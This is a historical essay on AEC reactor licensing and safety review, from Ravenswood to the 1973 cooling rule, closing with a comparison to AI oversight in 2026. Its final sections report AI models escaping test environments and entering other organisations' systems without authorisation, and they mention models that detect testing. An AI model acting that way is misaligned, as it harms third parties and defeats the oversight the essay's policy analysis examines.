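All of this came after Hiroshima, so fear of the bomb can't be ruled out as a cause based on the dates. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98 per cent of people in a survey of Americans knew about the bombs dropped on Japan. Fear of the bomb helped persuade Congress to create a government monopoly, which gave the AEC reactors to review. But Teller's committee worked in private, mostly on government reactors that the public knew little about, and nobody outside was pressing it to be strict.

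Fallout had a clearer effect on dose limits. Walker calls the controversy a major influence on the AEC's radiation standards, because scientific bodies sharply reduced the doses they recommended for workers and the public, and the AEC adopted their figures. But the reductions had begun before the controversy. By 1948 the main American body, the National Committee on Radiation Protection, had agreed to halve its 1934 limit for workers, because atomic programmes were growing and radiation could now injure many more people.

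The effect of fallout fears on the 1957 law that required public hearings and published advice is harder to judge. Anderson's proposals came out of the Detroit dispute, but he made them while the public was learning to distrust the AEC's assurances about fallout, and that distrust may have helped him.

Officials feared that one bad accident would destroy the industry. Before Bravo, the AEC by its own account worried more about an accident at a reactor like those at Hanford than about fallout. Officials were partly afraid of what the public would think after a disaster. They therefore had a reason to be careful even when 69 per cent of people were unafraid, because the industry could lose that goodwill.

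When opposition appeared in the 1960s, the AEC changed some of its vocabulary. The "hazards summary report" became the "safety analysis report", and the "maximum credible accident" became the "design basis accident". In 1965 William Shoup, president of the American Nuclear Society, suggested that the industry stop discussing safety procedures in public and adopt a friendly symbol called "Able Atom". High-school students would compete to design it.

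### Ravenswood

Consolidated Edison applied in December 1962 to build a 1,000-megawatt (electric) nuclear plant at Ravenswood in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. Underground power lines in New York City cost the company about $3 million a mile, so it wanted the plant close to its customers. Five million people lived or worked within five miles of the site during the day. The AEC's siting calculation called for an exclusion distance of one mile, but the company's proposed plot measured 675 by 550 feet.

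The company proposed a concrete containment seven feet thick, with two steel linings, as a substitute for distance from populated areas. Pumps would keep the space between the linings below atmospheric pressure and return any leakage to the inside. Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, said such a plant would be safe in Times Square.

Local people objected to the plant proposed for Queens. In February 1963, between 250 and 300 of them filled a church hall there, where a biology professor told them that no dose of radiation was safe, an idea the fallout dispute had made familiar. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the Joint Committee that he "would not dream of living" in Queens if the plant were there. In June the City Council heard 59 witnesses on a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city.

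Meanwhile, the AEC staff's own calculations indicated that people nearby could receive more than the siting guide's reference doses even if every safety feature worked as planned. The staff told the Safeguards Committee, and apparently the company, that the problem of guaranteeing "essentially zero release" after a major accident appeared "overwhelming". Some committee members also had doubts.

Consolidated Edison withdrew in January 1964, saying it could buy cheaper hydroelectric power from Canada. The quoted price was 5 to 6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, against 6.5 to 7 for Ravenswood, but it covered delivery only to the edge of the company's territory. It left out the cost of lines into the city, and avoiding that cost had been the main argument for building in Queens. Walker thinks the reviewers' doubts played a major and perhaps decisive part in the withdrawal. The protests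 made the project politically awkward, but the staff had enough reason to object without them.

### Bodega Bay

The opposition at Bodega Bay did more to shape the review. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build a 325-megawatt (electric) plant on a headland about 50 miles north-west of San Francisco. David Pesonen, who led the main group of opponents, later said they had known little about radiation at first and that "our concern was scenery". The AEC had no power to refuse a reactor for spoiling a view, so the opponents turned to safety. Pesonen measured the site as about 1,000 feet from the edge of the San Andreas fault zone. Under the AEC's guide, a reactor should be at least a quarter of a mile (1,320 feet) from an active fault.

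On Memorial Day 1963 the protesters released 1,500 balloons, each with a message saying that it could represent a radioactive molecule of strontium-90 or iodine-131. Pesonen's group recruited a seismologist, Pierre Saint-Amand, who said that a worse foundation "would be difficult to envision". The group also persuaded the Secretary of the Interior, Stewart Udall, to raise the earthquake danger with the AEC. Udall offered geologists from the US Geological Survey, though the AEC was already consulting them.

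The AEC's staff and the Safeguards Committee had given the site preliminary approval that spring, provided that digging revealed no new problem. In September a Survey geologist and one of the company's consultants found a fault in the excavation. The Survey's geologists later thought an earthquake could shift the ground there by up to three feet, though they considered this unlikely. The company redesigned the plant to sit on a bed of special sand, with three feet of clearance around its walls.

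In October 1964 the Safeguards Committee accepted this design, but the AEC's staff rejected it. The staff objected that nobody could test it, and that a large reactor should not be "a pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles". California's governor then urged the company to go elsewhere. The company withdrew three days after the AEC published the two opinions, having spent $4 million and dug a hole 73 feet deep.

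The staff's refusal decided the case, because to go ahead the company would have had to defend the plant against the AEC's own engineers at a contested hearing. Walker thinks the protesters also played an important part, though one that nobody can measure. They found a hostile expert and made it harder for the AEC to settle a close question in the company's favour. But the fault would probably have been found without them, because the approval already depended on what the digging showed.

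### Dread, and two historians' explanations

Public fear of reactors grew later. People's willingness to live near a plant fell steadily from the early 1970s, according to *Public opinion and nuclear energy*, a book on attitudes before and after Three Mile Island. Gallup found 45 per cent opposed to a plant in their own area in 1976, 60 per cent in 1979 after Three Mile Island, and 73 per cent in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. Support for nuclear power in general lasted longer. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one in October 1978, according to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*.

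The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues studied this fear in the late 1970s. They asked people in Oregon to rate thirty activities and technologies for risk, and for qualities such as dread, control and familiarity. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a panel of experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members and students expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were thinking of a rare catastrophe they could not control. X-rays aroused much less dread, so radiation alone does not explain the result.

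This research helps explain why a low estimated probability often fails to reassure people. But the samples were small and local, and the participants answered after a decade of protests and critical books, so their answers cannot show what people felt in 1947 or 1957. The polls and the refused X-rays suggest that medical radiation may have worried Americans more than power plants did in those years.

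In his 1988 book *Nuclear Fear*, the historian Spencer Weart argues that people already associated radium and the idea of transmuting elements with death rays, mad scientists and golden cities before anyone split an atom, and that they later attached these images to bombs and then to reactors. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a conference paper from the industry's Council for Energy Awareness, finds a similar mixture of hope and fear in polls from the 1940s to the 1990s.

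Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991) argues that specialists in and around the federal government created the demand for nuclear power when utilities and consumers were not asking for it. These specialists also raised the first safety concerns, mostly among themselves. As more disciplines became involved, the experts' disagreements spread beyond the AEC and gave citizens arguments they could use.

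Balogh's account fits the early record better. The AEC had to offer free research and fuel to attract utilities, and safety review began in private among specialists. It also fits the difference between the Detroit hearing, where no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions, and Bodega Bay, where the opponents had Saint-Amand's report and the Survey's findings. Weart's explanation fits the calm of 1956 less well, although he can reply that the hopeful images were stronger then. It is more useful for explaining the later protests, from the Bodega balloons to a 1969 advertisement for a book criticizing nuclear power that said the Hiroshima bomb was "alive-and ticking-in Indian Point".

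## Case-by-case decisions and written design criteria

The AEC's staff rejected the Bodega Bay plant in October 1964 because its engineers did not trust an untested foundation, not because the design broke a written rule. The AEC had a guide on where to put reactors but nothing comparable on how to design them. It published a first draft of general design criteria in November 1965 and adopted a final version in February 1971. By then it had issued construction permits for dozens of large plants.

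### Judging one plant at a time

To get a construction permit, a company had to offer "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run its reactor without endangering the public, a standard that nobody defined numerically. According to Walker, the AEC's staff examined the site, the calculations, the containment and the safety systems, and usually found something missing or unsatisfactory. The staff then met with the utility and the manufacturer until they settled their differences.

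Reviewers filled the gaps with engineering judgement and their own earlier decisions. When Commonwealth Edison applied in 1966 to build a third reactor at Dresden, identical to the second, one member of the Safeguards Committee expected "a very easy time". Committee members knew that companies would treat each approval as a precedent. When they accepted the second Dresden reactor in 1965, several insisted on warning the industry that the decision did not extend to sites nearer cities.

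Case-by-case review suited a period of untried designs. In the first ten years, companies and cities proposed reactors cooled by water, sodium, gas and organic liquid. A detailed rule for one type could have been useless for the next, or tied the industry to a design that turned out badly. Reviewers could ask for what each plant needed, such as the new containment at Piqua.

Applicants could not know in advance what the reviewers would ask for. One observer compared a utility seeking a permit to a rider "starting a cross country race on a foggy night". The staff and the Safeguards Committee were satisfied with the application for Oyster Creek in New Jersey, but when the licensing board granted the permit in December 1964, it withheld its final approval until the company supplied more technical data. Harold Price complained that the board wanted details the AEC had never required at that stage,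 and some that it had never required at all. The commissioners sided with the board.

The AEC also required a late design change at Oyster Creek, insisting on better emergency cooling when construction was more than half finished and the owner hoped to start the plant in April 1968. Then, after a leak during testing, inspectors found cracks in 123 of the 137 short steel tubes that held the control rod housings, and bad welds on all 137. The plant began commercial operation in December 1969, twenty months late. Changing requirements caused only part of the delay, and clearer design criteria would not have prevented the bad welds.

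### Larger plants and a rush of orders

Orders for reactors surged in the mid-1960s. The division that reviewed applications had 32 engineers in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967, but federal budget limits then nearly stopped its growth. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection cases grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases. By 1970 the staff took more than eighteen months on average to process an application for a construction permit.

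In 1965 the AEC asked a panel drawn mostly from the industry how to simplify licensing. The panel wanted companies to get a permit in about six months instead of a year, and it called for written design criteria. The panel thought these would show applicants what to expect, give witnesses a framework for their testimony, and limit "harassment by intervenors" on irrelevant grounds. The criteria were therefore meant to speed up licensing as well as make plants safer.

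Larger plants also raised new doubts about reactor pressure vessels. Reviewers had always treated a burst vessel as too unlikely to consider, though it could disable the emergency cooling and throw fragments through the containment. In November 1965 the Safeguards Committee told the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, that a burst was very unlikely, but asked for better vessel inspections and for designs that could survive one.

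One industry representative asked, "Where is it going to stop?" The question was fair, because without written limits a reviewer could always think of one more failure to guard against. But the committee was concerned because larger vessels had thicker walls, nobody was inspecting them regularly in service, and researchers had only begun to study how radiation changes steel. The AEC tightened its standards for making and inspecting vessels. By July 1968 the committee was pleased with the progress on quality but saw less progress on designs that could survive a burst vessel.

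### The core-melt debate of 1966

In June 1966 the Safeguards Committee asked Commonwealth Edison and General Electric what a melted core would do to the third Dresden reactor. Neither company had a satisfactory answer. The committee postponed its decisions on that plant and on the second Indian Point reactor, which at 916 electric megawatts would be three times as large as the first reactor at Indian Point.

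The members worried that molten fuel would melt through the vessel and then through the concrete base of the containment into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down through the earth, as if toward China. Molten fuel might also break the containment by causing a steam explosion when it met water, or by releasing explosive gases.

Neither manufacturer had a proven way to cope with a melted core. General Electric had already planned spray and injection systems, and it agreed to add a system for flooding the core. Westinghouse, which was designing the Indian Point reactor, offered two flooding systems and a water-cooled "core catcher" to stop and solidify fuel that had melted through the vessel. It did not rely on the catcher as its main protection.

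The committee decided to accept both plants and write to Seaborg about its doubts. Its chairman, David Okrent, and two colleagues drafted a letter asking for more reliable emergency cooling and for plants that could withstand a meltdown even if that cooling failed. They wanted the research and design work to be well advanced within two years. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back, because they thought the public might misunderstand it and Seaborg feared it would harm the industry. Some committee members protested that they had linked their approval of the plants to the letter. The committee agreed to wait for a task force to study the question. The 1957 law required the AEC to publish the committee's report on each application, but it did not cover the general letter, which the committee never sent.

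William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. The AEC asked for a report within about two months and published one a year later, in October 1967.

The task force considered a complete break of the largest coolant pipe. If the emergency cooling then failed, it expected the core to melt and probably to penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days. Walker calls the task force's report the first official public acknowledgement that a loss of coolant could lead to a breach of containment.

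The members still thought the AEC could place "sufficient reliance" on existing emergency cooling. Their evidence came from small laboratory experiments. Because many of the group's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact", Ergen and a few others considered publishing a dissent, but they settled for changes to the text. The Safeguards Committee had most wanted the task force to examine plants that could survive a meltdown without emergency cooling, but the task force recommended only a small research effort on them. The AEC's press release did not mention the findings.

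From then on, the AEC concentrated on preventing a meltdown. This was defensible, since nobody had a proven core catcher. But the containment was no longer an independent barrier, because a failure of the emergency cooling could also breach it. Some older plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling. The staff advised their owners to determine, as a top priority, whether these plants could withstand a loss of coolant.

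### From draft criteria to a binding rule

The AEC's staff was writing its design criteria during this argument. It had a list of 33 in May 1965, published 27 that November and 70 in July 1967, and ended with 55 in February 1971. Most of the criteria set a goal and let the designer choose how to meet it. Stephen Hanauer, then a member of the Safeguards Committee, called the criteria "pious platitudes" but saw "no great harm" in issuing them. The table tracks the requirement for emergency cooling.

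| Version | Legal status | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Staff draft, May 1965 | None | At least two independent cooling systems, if the plant needed safeguards to keep its containment from rupturing |
| Criterion 44, July 1967 | Proposal, for use as interim guidance | At least two emergency core cooling systems, preferably of different design principles, each able to provide "abundant" cooling |
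| Criterion 35, February 1971 | Minimum requirement for water-cooled plants | One system able to provide "abundant" cooling, with enough duplicate equipment |

The first version aimed to protect the containment. By 1967 the staff wanted to protect the core, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)'s *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) called for enough cooling to handle a leak of any size, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. The AEC did not adopt the 1967 list. It invited comments for sixty days and stated that the criteria "would not add any new requirements". The Atomic Industrial Forum and Westinghouse each suggested changes to 68 of the 70 criteria.

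In a paper later released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, the staff explained why it dropped the requirement for a second cooling system. Some commenters had argued that two independent systems were unnecessary, and the staff agreed to accept one system with sufficient redundancy. Duplicate pumps and valves protect a plant when one of them breaks, but they give less protection against design mistakes because every copy has the same flaw. Two systems that work on different principles are less likely to share a flaw, so the final wording gave weaker protection against design mistakes.

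The Safeguards Committee got less of what it wanted on containment. In March 1967 it had asked for its comments to be included in the text "to the maximum extent practical" (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits*, 1967). It wanted a containment that would prevent a large radioactive release even if the emergency cooling failed. The published proposal would have required only a "considerable margin" for chemical reactions after such a failure. Industry objected that it made no sense to design a containment for failed emergency cooling, because the containment could not survive without that cooling. The staff then reduced the requirement to a margin that allowed for emergency cooling working poorly.

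Some criteria were more exact, such as the one in the 1967 proposal that put into writing the AEC's control rod policy after the SL-1 accident.

The AEC adopted the final criteria on 20 February 1971, and they took effect in May, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). They made the AEC's demands easier to predict, but reviewers still had to use judgement. For example, the criteria required "abundant" cooling without specifying how much water that meant or how hot the fuel could get.

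### Limits for emergency cooling

That same winter, the AEC received results that cast doubt on existing emergency cooling systems. In small-scale tests in Idaho, steam had kept emergency water out of a model core. Researchers at Oak Ridge found that the fuel cladding could fail sooner than manufacturers claimed.

Most plants used zirconium alloy cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the cladding shatters, the fuel can collapse into a mass that water cannot flow through. Manufacturers said the cladding would hold up to 2,700°F (1,480°C). In tests at Oak Ridge, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,370°C), and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F (1,070°C). It could also swell much more than industry tests had indicated, enough to obstruct the flow of water.

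On 19 June 1971 the AEC issued interim limits. They required that, after a loss of coolant, the cladding get no hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C), that no more than 1 per cent of it react with steam or water, and that it cool before it became brittle. Because of the Idaho tests, manufacturers also had to assume that the plant would lose any emergency water injected while the broken pipe was still emptying, which was a quarter to a third of the total. Some utilities would have to reduce their reactors' power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at two plants in Florida and 2 per cent at the second Indian Point reactor. Owners of reactors licensed before 1968 had until July 1974 to improve their systems.

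The AEC published these limits before its task force had finished studying the problem. Walker thinks the agency hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, and the Joint Committee was about to open hearings on licensing delays.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was contesting the licence of a plant in Massachusetts, called the 2,300°F limit too high and wanted a moratorium on new operating licences. Researchers at Oak Ridge privately shared some of its doubts about the limits. They found that cladding could become brittle well below 2,300°F if it stayed hot for long enough. The AEC's instruction to cool the cladding before it became brittle covered this case in principle, but gave designers no numerical limit for it.

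In December 1971 the licensing board for the second Indian Point reactor said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant a licence. The AEC moved the dispute from individual cases to a single national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and researchers from the national laboratories testified about doubts they had mostly expressed in private. Unlike the unions in the Detroit case, these opponents had their own technical experts.

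The AEC's final rule, in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,200°C). It also allowed no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness to oxidize, a limit that takes account of how long the metal stays hot. The critics did not get their moratorium, but the rule was stricter and more exact than the AEC's first version. Walker thinks the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved resolvable with time, money and effort.

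### How the early licences stood up

The first Indian Point reactor, an early plant, shut down permanently in October 1974 because its emergency cooling did not meet the new rules.

In 1977 the NRC began its Systematic Evaluation Program, in which it compared eleven other old plants, including Oyster Creek and the original Yankee plant, with the standards then in force, using a list of 137 safety topics. It required changes at some plants, for example to protect them better against earthquakes and severe weather, but it accepted many of the differences it found. That is some evidence that the early reviewers had judged well. But the NRC was deciding whether licensed plants were safe enough to keep running, which is an easier test than whether it would license the same designs again. Yankee closed in the early 1990s amid doubts about whether radiation had made its vessel brittle, a question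 the Safeguards Committee had raised about reactor vessels in 1965.

The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 was a harder test, because the plant's owner had compared its design with the draft criteria. According to *Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria*, an appendix to the plant's safety report, reviewers judged the first two reactors against the 1965 draft and the third against the 1967 draft. The owner later compared all three with the 1967 draft, which called for noncombustible and fire-resistant materials "whenever practical", and concluded that the plant conformed, citing the use of such materials "throughout the plant".

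The fire started when a candle ignited a temporary seal made of flammable polyurethane. The owner had also reported that its circuits were separated enough for the protection systems to survive any single event, but this one fire nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment. Because of a written criterion, everyone had considered fire, but the wording was so loose that the owner could claim compliance and the reviewers could accept the claim. The NRC responded with a series of new fire protection regulations.

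At Three Mile Island, the plant had working emergency cooling, but the operators cut it back by mistake. The 1967 proposal had called for systems that could handle leaks of every size, including one as small as a leak through a stuck valve. The design criteria required instruments in general terms but did not specify a gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, which the plant lacked.

The accident went well beyond the limits in the cooling rule. Far more than 1 per cent of the cladding reacted with steam, and the resulting hydrogen burned inside the containment, which held. But the accident did not show whether a containment could withstand what had worried the Safeguards Committee in 1966, because the molten fuel stayed inside the vessel.

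### Too lax or too cautious

According to the NRC, a growing number of critics charged during the 1960s that the AEC's rules were not rigorous enough. Some of the AEC's decisions support their charge. It persuaded the Safeguards Committee to withhold its letter on melted cores, and it said as little as possible about the Ergen findings. It also cut spending on safety research for light-water reactors from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971, partly because it gave priority to breeder reactors.

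Companies complained that licensing was too strict. One utility executive called it "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". In 1968 Representative Craig Hosmer suggested, half-jokingly, that Congress should abolish the Safeguards Committee, and his industry audience gave him a standing ovation.

Both complaints had some basis, and they were partly about the same practice. The AEC issued permits before it had answered important safety questions, which critics saw as lax. Once it had answers, it demanded changes to plants already designed or built, which owners saw as excessive. Earlier research would have reduced both problems. Written criteria helped less, because the staff could not write criteria that settled questions nobody had studied.

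President Trump accused the NRC of excessive caution in Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025. The order says the agency has tried to shield Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the consequences of that caution. It notes that the country authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that owners later completed, but that only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. It directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months.

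The comparison is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems. Reactor orders collapsed in the 1970s partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Many of the 133 reactors also needed later changes to their cooling, fire protection or operator training, so the AEC settled the safety questions more slowly than its early approvals suggest. But caution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. When a company gives up on a plant, the electricity has to come from another source with its own hazards, and no accident report follows.

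Since 2025, the NRC's official mission has included "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. In 2026 it shortened its hearings and narrowed the Safeguards Committee's reviews. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations, last checked for updates in August 2026, still describes the design criteria as minimum requirements. The criteria are only guidance for reactors that do not use water as a coolant, so reviewers of the new sodium, helium and molten-salt designs must again decide much of what to require one plant at a time.

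## Whether AI is following the same path

An American company that wants to run a reactor must persuade federal reviewers that the reactor is safe, even if the reviewers have few written rules for its design. No federal law puts the same duty on a company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model. As of December 2026, federal oversight of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, depends on companies' promises. Some of the nuclear history is recurring with AI, including outside reviewers, small accidents, arguments about insurance and proposals for compulsory testing. But the order is different, because Congress required licences before any company owned a power reactor, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

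### A voluntary accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

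The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then too, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

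The accord creates no legal duties, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AEC officials in 1955 also wanted to interfere as little as possible, but a company that ignored them could not legally build a reactor.

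The government does see some models before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration kept confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The AEC also tried to keep its experts' letter on the Detroit breeder reactor private in 1956, and Congress responded by making such letters public.

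The European Union has gone further than the United States. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, make its provider restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission's authority is closer to the power to shut down a running plant than to the power to refuse a construction permit.

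### Proposals for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories, for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 7,900 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take about a month.

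Developers would have to take part and hand over, on request, their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Testers would attack the models at least as hard as real attackers are likely to. A company that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release its model.

The bill does not require a model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even after an alarming test report. A reactor owner, by contrast, could not load fuel until the AEC had approved the finished plant. The bill also bans only giving people outside the company access to a model, so it would not stop the company from using a dangerous one itself.

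The programme is mainly meant to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for managing an AI that exceeds human abilities, including "potential nationalization". Nationalization would move AI towards state ownership, which is where the nuclear industry started. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

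By June 2026 the Senate had only referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled at the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and their leaders have called for a law, though the White House may resist one.

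Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved towards binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 he and his company favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. He thought a stricter law might demand pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026, he was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for a system like the one that certifies aeroplanes. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds.

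*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

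| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Must developers take part? | Could a government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | In effect | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Yes, to offer models in the EU | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | Yes | Only if the developer refuses to cooperate |
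| Amodei's June proposal | Not law | Yes, above a set amount of computing | Yes, for four kinds of danger |
| Reactor licensing under the 1954 Act, for comparison | Law since 1954 | Yes | Yes, before construction and again before operation |

Amodei's earlier worry about premature laws was reasonable, but the 1954 Act shows one way to address it. Congress left the details to expert reviewers who could reject applications, so it did not have to predict how a reactor would fail, although this created uncertainty for applicants.

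### Chips instead of fuel

The AEC owned the fuel that every reactor needed. AI's closest equivalent is the specialised computer chip, and private companies design, sell and own most of these chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, signed the accord alongside the developers that buy its products. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips, but a company in the United States does not need a licence to train a model on them.

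Chips would give a regulator less control than fuel did, even if the government owned them. A reactor needs fuel as long as it runs, so the AEC could stop one by taking the fuel back. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can run a copy on far fewer. The same chips are also used for scientific and commercial work, so a company's chips reveal less about its plans than enriched uranium would. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department outline automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, much like the fuel-accounting rules that Harold Price cut from an early AEC draft.

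Still, licensing does not require a government monopoly. Reactor licensing continued after government ownership of the fuel ended, and Congress could likewise ban unlicensed AI training above some amount of computing without owning the chips. But unlike the 1954 Act, a new AI law would have to deal with products that people already depend on.

The AEC's control of secret reactor data also gave it early notice of most projects. AI developers keep their methods as trade secrets, and the federal government depends largely on what they agree to show it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand the information. The public might not learn any more than it does now, though, because the testing would be classified.

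### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access is similar to an employee's. OpenAI has also let outside assessors work inside the company. These people have one advantage over the Safeguards Committee, whose members worked mostly from reports. Someone inside a company can watch the work and ask to see what the reports leave out.

The Safeguards Committee was more independent than AI evaluators are, because the law required its reviews, while AI companies choose whether to invite evaluators. Under the accord, the companies also hire their own auditors, who report to a committee of each company's directors.

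The companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so at first the auditor may have little to check them against. The early AEC reviewers also lacked written design criteria, but they could refuse a plant.

Amodei argues that voluntary steps can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The accord gives his argument some support, since it calls for outside checks at all six companies and came after his own call for embedded evaluators. But the timing does not prove that his call led to the accord. A company can also drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, which is when a legal requirement matters most.

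### Early incidents

AI developers have had accidents during tests, as reactor operators did in the 1950s. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI have also published accounts of their models going beyond the limits of a test.

These disclosures seem to have shaped the accord, which calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The SL-1 explosion prompted a similar promise from the AEC about control rods, but the AEC also used its power to change the licences of existing reactors. No federal agency has comparable power over American AI developers, so whether other developers benefit from one company's experience depends largely on what that company publishes and whether they act on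 it.

Some of the AI incidents also affected outsiders, while the American test-reactor accidents mostly hurt the operators or nobody. That makes the AI incidents stronger evidence that safeguards can fail. They are weaker evidence of how large a disaster could be, because a model's escape from a test into a computer system doesn't show that it could cause mass deaths. Comparing companies by their number of incidents would be misleading, because a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will appear less safe.

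Nuclear regulators were slow to apply the lessons of small accidents about human error. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it closed the particular gap a model had used without asking why nobody had noticed it.

### Estimating a catastrophe

The Brookhaven team could estimate the harm from a reactor accident but not its probability. For AI, the size of the harm is also hard to estimate. The damage depends on who uses a model and what they connect it to, so no fixed stock of dangerous material limits it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) supports the nuclear comparison but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

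Researchers have again turned to expert opinion. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer to one question was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Brookhaven's experts gave odds for one reactor in one year. The survey figure covers all future AI, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular model is safe to release or which of two models is safer.

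Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build AI. The same was true of reactors, and Norman Rasmussen's group eventually estimated their chance of disaster from the failure rates of their parts. But an AI model does not have separate parts with known failure rates. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so running many copies does not provide independent chances to avoid a mistake.

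The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an incident. The data could help with failures that testers can reproduce. It would be less reliable for models that can detect when they are being tested, which reactor parts such as valves could not do.

### Insurance on the Price-Anderson model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) was an early proposal to apply the Price-Anderson system to AI. The system would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the damage to vital infrastructure.

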